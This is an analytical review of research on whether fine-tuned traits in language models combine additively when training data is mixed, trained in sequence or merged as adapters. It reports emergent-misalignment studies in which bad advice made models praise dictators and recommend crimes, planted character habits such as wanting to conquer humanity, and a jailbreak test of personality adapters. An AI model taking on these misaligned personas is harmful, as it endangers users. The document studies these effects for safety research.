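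## Do traits trained into a model combine additively?

Researchers can train two traits into a model by mixing the examples of both and training once, by training on one set of examples and then the other, or by training a separate adapter for each trait and adding the weight changes. These methods may produce different models. With mixed examples, both traits shape the weights throughout training. With sequential training, the second round starts from a model that the first has changed, so the order can matter. Separate adapters don't affect each other's training, so an interaction can arise only when the combined model runs.

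### Mixing bad advice from several domains

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow harmful training. According to Nadaf's summary of their experiment, training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Presenting the same kind of code as material for a security course largely prevented the misalignment.

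In July 2026, Nadaf tested whether bad data from several domains has a larger effect when combined than when used separately. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a 230,447-token mixture of bad examples about medicine, finance, sports and code. The main outcome was the log probability, in nats, of prepared misaligned answers to questions outside the training domains. This value can rise a lot while the model still rarely gives such answers.

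The usual additive prediction doesn't work here. Training on a single domain raised the log probability by roughly 118 nats, so the additive prediction for four domains is about 470, but training on a mixture of all four raised it by only 128.2. Training on a mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Most of the change therefore seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning, which the additive prediction counts four times.

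Nadaf made two other comparisons instead. The first used a merged model, made by training one adapter per domain, each on a quarter of the data, and adding the four weight changes without further training. This merged model reached 115.6 nats, 12.6 fewer than the model trained on the mixture (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). The second comparison, with the harmless mixture of the same size and variety, gave a surplus of 13.0 nats. The merged model and the harmless mixture happened to have almost the same score, so the close agreement between the two results is less reassuring than it looks.

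Neither comparison is an interaction contrast. The first compares two ways of combining the same four domains, and the second compares bad data with harmless data. An interaction contrast would also need harmless training runs matching the single-domain runs. If we use the harmless mixture as a rough baseline, each bad domain adds about 3 nats, and the additive prediction for all four is about 127, close to the observed 128.2. But an error of one nat in the single-domain figure would shift that prediction by four, and the single-domain adapters had less training data. The study therefore can't establish whether the domains' effects add.

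The first comparison also changes sign when we take the aligned answers into account. Nadaf measured the log probability of prepared aligned answers as well, and the full margin is the difference between the two. These are the changes from the original model in nats, some of them worked out from the published differences:

| | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
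| Trained on the bad mixture | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 |
| Four bad adapters merged | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 |
| Trained on the harmless mixture | +115.2 | +77.2 | +38.0 |

Training on the mixture made both kinds of answer more probable than merging did, but the increase was larger for aligned answers. On the full margin, the mixture is 9.2 nats below the merged model, though still 6.3 above the harmless mixture. Nadaf chose the misaligned answers as the main measure before the experiment, so the results couldn't have influenced that choice. But the margin is arguably closer to behavior, because whether a model gives a good or a bad answer depends on the probability of both. The study didn't find out why fine-tuning on bad data makes aligned answers more probable.

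Among the pairs of domains, training on finance and sports together gave 6.0 nats more than merging their adapters, while the two pairs that included code gave no surplus. The four-domain surplus was little more than a quarter of the threshold Nadaf had set in advance, which was 40% of a single domain's effect, or about 44 to 47 nats.

The judged answers confirmed that bad data causes misalignment, but they did not confirm that spreading the data over more domains makes the misalignment worse. The judge marked 26.9% of answers as misaligned after training on the bad mixture and 1.0% after training on the harmless one. The average rate after training on a single bad domain was 15.4%, but the difference from 26.9% could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Training on code and finance together produced the highest rate, 41.0%, although that pair showed no surplus in log probability.

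The domains seem to share a mechanism, which would limit how far their effects can add. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. When Nadaf removed the "reckless persona" directions from the activations throughout training, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate learning that advice from becoming broadly misaligned.

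### Training in sequence

Hahm and colleagues' experiment with invented characters, published in October 2026, has a two-by-two design. A character's second habit appeared only in models trained both on 1,000 documents about the character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers showing its first habit. The rate was zero in the other three cells, so the interaction contrast equals the rate in models given both kinds of training. It ranges from 49 to 93 percentage points across the three characters in Qwen3.5-9B, and the lowest figure, 23 points, is for gpt-oss-20B. As in the earlier study of alignment fine-tuning and model identity, the interaction is between training and another factor, not between two traits.

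The zeros alone can't rule out the floor effect discussed earlier. Even if all 1,200 responses from the cells with only one stage of training were independent, the average rate in those cells could be as high as 0.25%, which is high enough for effects that add in log odds to produce the joint rates.

Further tests on Qwen3.5-9B make this explanation unlikely. Hahm and colleagues took models that had already learned from the documents and trained them on habits similar to the first one. They also tried to bring out the first habit with prompts or steering instead of training. The percentages below are rates of the second habit:

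| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| First habit | Prefers owls | Favors quantum research | Explains science like a rubber duck |
| Second habit | Prefers acacia trees | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages human friendships |
| Training on similar habits | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 4% (Mickey Mouse), 0% (teacher) |
| Prompt for the first habit | 56% | 47% | 45% |
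| Steering toward the first habit, best setting | 60% | 90% | 70% |

A floor effect could explain these results only if training a model to like owls pushed it toward acacia trees much more than training it to like eagles does, even if it had never read about Acaciawl. Quantum research would also need its own link to conquering humanity, and rubber ducks to ending friendships. It is much more plausible that the documents created these links.

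The documents for Acaciawl came close to stating the interaction, because the instructions for writing them specified that anyone who prefers another animal to owls also prefers another tree to acacias. The model was therefore partly told about the difference between owls and eagles. Ducky is better evidence, because the instructions for that character contained no such rule.

Links between habits can also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents that paired each character's second habit with a third, such as recommending whisky as a gift for classmates. No document described the first and third habits together. After they trained on only the first habit, the third appeared in 100% of responses for Acaciawl, 71% for Quanquer and 64% for Ducky.

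The choice of which habit to train can also matter. Training on the second habit brought out the first in 100% of responses for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but in none for Ducky. The researchers suggest that Ducky's training answers, which used an ordinary voice to discourage friendships, may have taught the model not to sound like a rubber duck. It is therefore risky to assume that training on one trait and then another will have the same effect in reverse order.

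To test the floor directly, one could swap the materials, for example by giving owl training to a model that had been trained only on text about Quanquer. If owl training has its own hidden effect on the preference for acacias, the log odds of naming an acacia as the favorite tree should rise in that model too.

### Adding separately trained weight changes

If W is a weight matrix and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes from two adapters, the combined matrix is:

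W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

The numbers s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each adapter. Researchers call this method task arithmetic. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim) applies the same idea to whole models. It subtracts the original weights from those of a model fine-tuned on a personality trait and merges the differences.

The weights add exactly, but their effects need not. Suppose a network has just two layers and both are linear, with weights U and V. One adapter changes these by U₁ and V₁, and the other by U₂ and V₂. For an input x, the output with both adapters is (V + V₁ + V₂)(U + U₁ + U₂)x, and the interaction contrast is:

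(V₁U₂ + V₂U₁)x

Each adapter's change to the second layer acts on the other adapter's change to the first. Two steering vectors added to this network would not interact, because the network is linear. In a real model, weight changes therefore have a source of interaction besides the nonlinear steps, one that steering vectors lack.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) reports that adapters for the Big Five personality traits combine "approximately additively" across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its most detailed tests used Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the researchers combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion. Conscientiousness stayed close to its score with the first adapter alone, and extraversion stayed close to its score with the second alone. The effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

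Another test varied the strengths of an openness adapter and a neuroticism adapter over a grid that included negative values. Each trait changed relatively independently of the other adapter. This is the best design of the group because it covers a response surface instead of one corner. But the charts of the joint scores don't give exact values, so interaction contrasts can't be calculated from them for either pair. Also, a match between a trait's joint score and its single-adapter score supports additivity only if the other adapter alone has no effect on that trait.

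*Persona Cartography* trained its control adapter with the same method but with instructions not to change any of the Big Five traits. When a user wrongly told Llama that it had made a mistake, the control adapter still increased how often Llama apologized, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. A test for interactions in apologies would therefore need the control adapter in place of each missing trait adapter.

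A model can take only so many adapters at once before it loses capability. The researchers combined five adapters, one for each trait, at random strengths and tested Llama's general knowledge. Accuracy usually didn't drop when the strengths summed to about 2 or less, but a drop was much more likely above that. Five adapters at full strength sum to 5, so a personality that mixes all five has to use most of them at low strength to preserve accuracy. Larger models seemed to lose much less accuracy.

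Combining agreeableness with conscientiousness had a practical benefit on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Raising agreeableness alone made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones, while raising conscientiousness alone had little effect on either. Raising both reduced harmful compliance with only a minimal increase in unnecessary refusals. This looks like an interaction, since conscientiousness seemed to cancel the side effect of agreeableness despite having little effect on refusals by itself. However, the combinations also used rescaled adapters, so a weaker dose of agreeableness might have done as well without conscientiousness. Testing that dose alone would settle the question.

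### An explicit interaction term

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, added an interaction term to the weights themselves. For two adapters, their formula is:

s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + s₁s₂ηR

R is an extra set of weight changes, scaled by η, that takes effect only when both adapters are on. It plays the same role as the cross term in a response surface. The researchers trained R to make the adapters' effects on the log probability of each possible next token add up. If their effects already added up on this scale, the model would need no correction.

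They trained adapters for elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language, and tested all eight combinations with 100 prompts in three models. These are the average rates at which responses showed the intended styles:

| Model | Plain addition | With interaction terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5% | 68.5% |

The gains could be small because the styles already combined almost additively when the adapters were simply added, or because the correction learned too little in its 100 training steps. Each figure averages a style's rate over every combination that includes it, so we can't tell how much adding a second or third adapter weakened that style. The experiment included every cell needed for interaction contrasts, so publishing each cell's rates would be enough to calculate them.

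A second result from Kunda and colleagues suggests that adapters at full strength are well outside the range where a model responds linearly. The researchers converted each adapter into steering vectors that match its effect at very small strengths, averaged over many prompts. When they applied these vectors at every layer, the styles appeared in 76.4% of cases in Qwen, 32.6% in Mistral and 33.7% in Gemma, less often than with the adapters in all three models. Some of this drop comes from using the same vectors for every prompt, so nonlinearity doesn't explain all of it.

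### A direct test of additivity

An independent project tested additivity more directly. It trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, one per personality adjective, and built a weight direction for each of the Big Five from the adapters for opposite adjectives. *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes*, the project's notes on the experiment, describes ten mixtures of these directions, each tested on 24 prompts at several strengths. A judge scored each response from 1 to 7 on all five traits. The median deviation from the additive prediction was 53% of the predicted effect and about 2.5 times the judge's noise. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft summary of the project, concludes that weight arithmetic does not control the traits independently.

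The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than these figures suggest. The noise figure of 0.32 points is for one set of five trait scores, but the deviation combines the errors of up to four such sets. Noise alone would therefore typically produce a deviation of about 0.55 to 0.63. The observed median was 0.78, or 1.2 to 1.4 times as large.

The size of the mixtures may also have inflated the deviation. The project shrank each mixture to the same size as a single direction, so an equal mixture of two contains only 71% of each. The notes define the additive prediction as the sum of the two separate effects. If the calculation didn't also reduce that sum to 71%, perfectly linear effects would show a deviation of 29%.

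The results at different strengths fit noise better than a smooth interaction. *Behaviour*, another of the project's pages, explains that a strength of 2 is one full adapter. The median deviation, calculated from the published table, was 60% of the prediction at a strength of 1 and 51% at a strength of 2. A second-order interaction would roughly double this percentage when the strength doubles, because the contrast would grow fourfold while the separate effects would only double.

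The project also suggests that directions combine well when added and badly when one is subtracted from another. That suggestion is based on a single subtraction, extraversion minus conscientiousness, where the deviation was 146%. But the largest deviation in the table, 184%, came from adding agreeableness and conscientiousness. The published figures give the size of each deviation but not its sign, so readers can't tell whether any mixture was super-additive.

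The same project combined training and prompting for one trait at a time and measured how far each moved the model's activations in the direction of the trait. On a scale where the prompt alone moved them 1.00, the trained adapter alone moved them 0.70, and both together moved them 1.18, well below the sum of 1.70. If two ways of inducing the same trait can fall this far short of adding up, a similar shortfall between two different traits would not show that they conflict.

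### How far each route's evidence goes

The three routes rest on different amounts of evidence, and most of it comes from small models:

| Route | Study | Models with joint results | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Nadaf | One | Needs harmless single-domain runs |
| Sequence | Hahm and colleagues | Two, with three characters each | 23 to 93 points, between training stages |
| Added weights | *Persona Cartography* | Six, with the detailed pairs in one | Charts without exact values |
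| Added weights | Kunda and colleagues | Three | Only averages over combinations |
| Added weights | *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* | One | Only the size of deviations |

The sequence experiment shows the clearest interaction, but its documents deliberately linked the two habits. The experiments on added weights better address whether ordinary traits interact. They suggest that two adapters combined at moderate strength mostly keep their intended effects, though their side effects are less predictable.

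Few studies of any of these routes repeat the training. Nadaf and Kunda and colleagues calculated their error margins by resampling prompts, and Hahm and colleagues used ten seeds to sample responses. Neither approach measures the variation between training runs, which the five-ingredient study estimated by training every configuration twice. The 134-adapter project retrained 40 of its adapters from a different random start. Each retrained adapter was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133, and the similarities between traits hardly changed. This suggests that individual adapters are reproducible, but the project didn't repeat its mixtures with the retrained adapters.

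The routes also differ in how many training runs they need. Testing all ten pairs of Big Five traits with three training seeds takes 21 runs if researchers add weights, for five trait adapters and two controls per seed. Mixtures take 48 runs because every pair needs its own run. Sequences take 111 if researchers test both orders and use neutral training in place of any missing trait. Adding weights needs the fewest runs, but its results may not hold for the other routes. In Nadaf's experiment, merging and joint training gave reliably different results with the same four domains.
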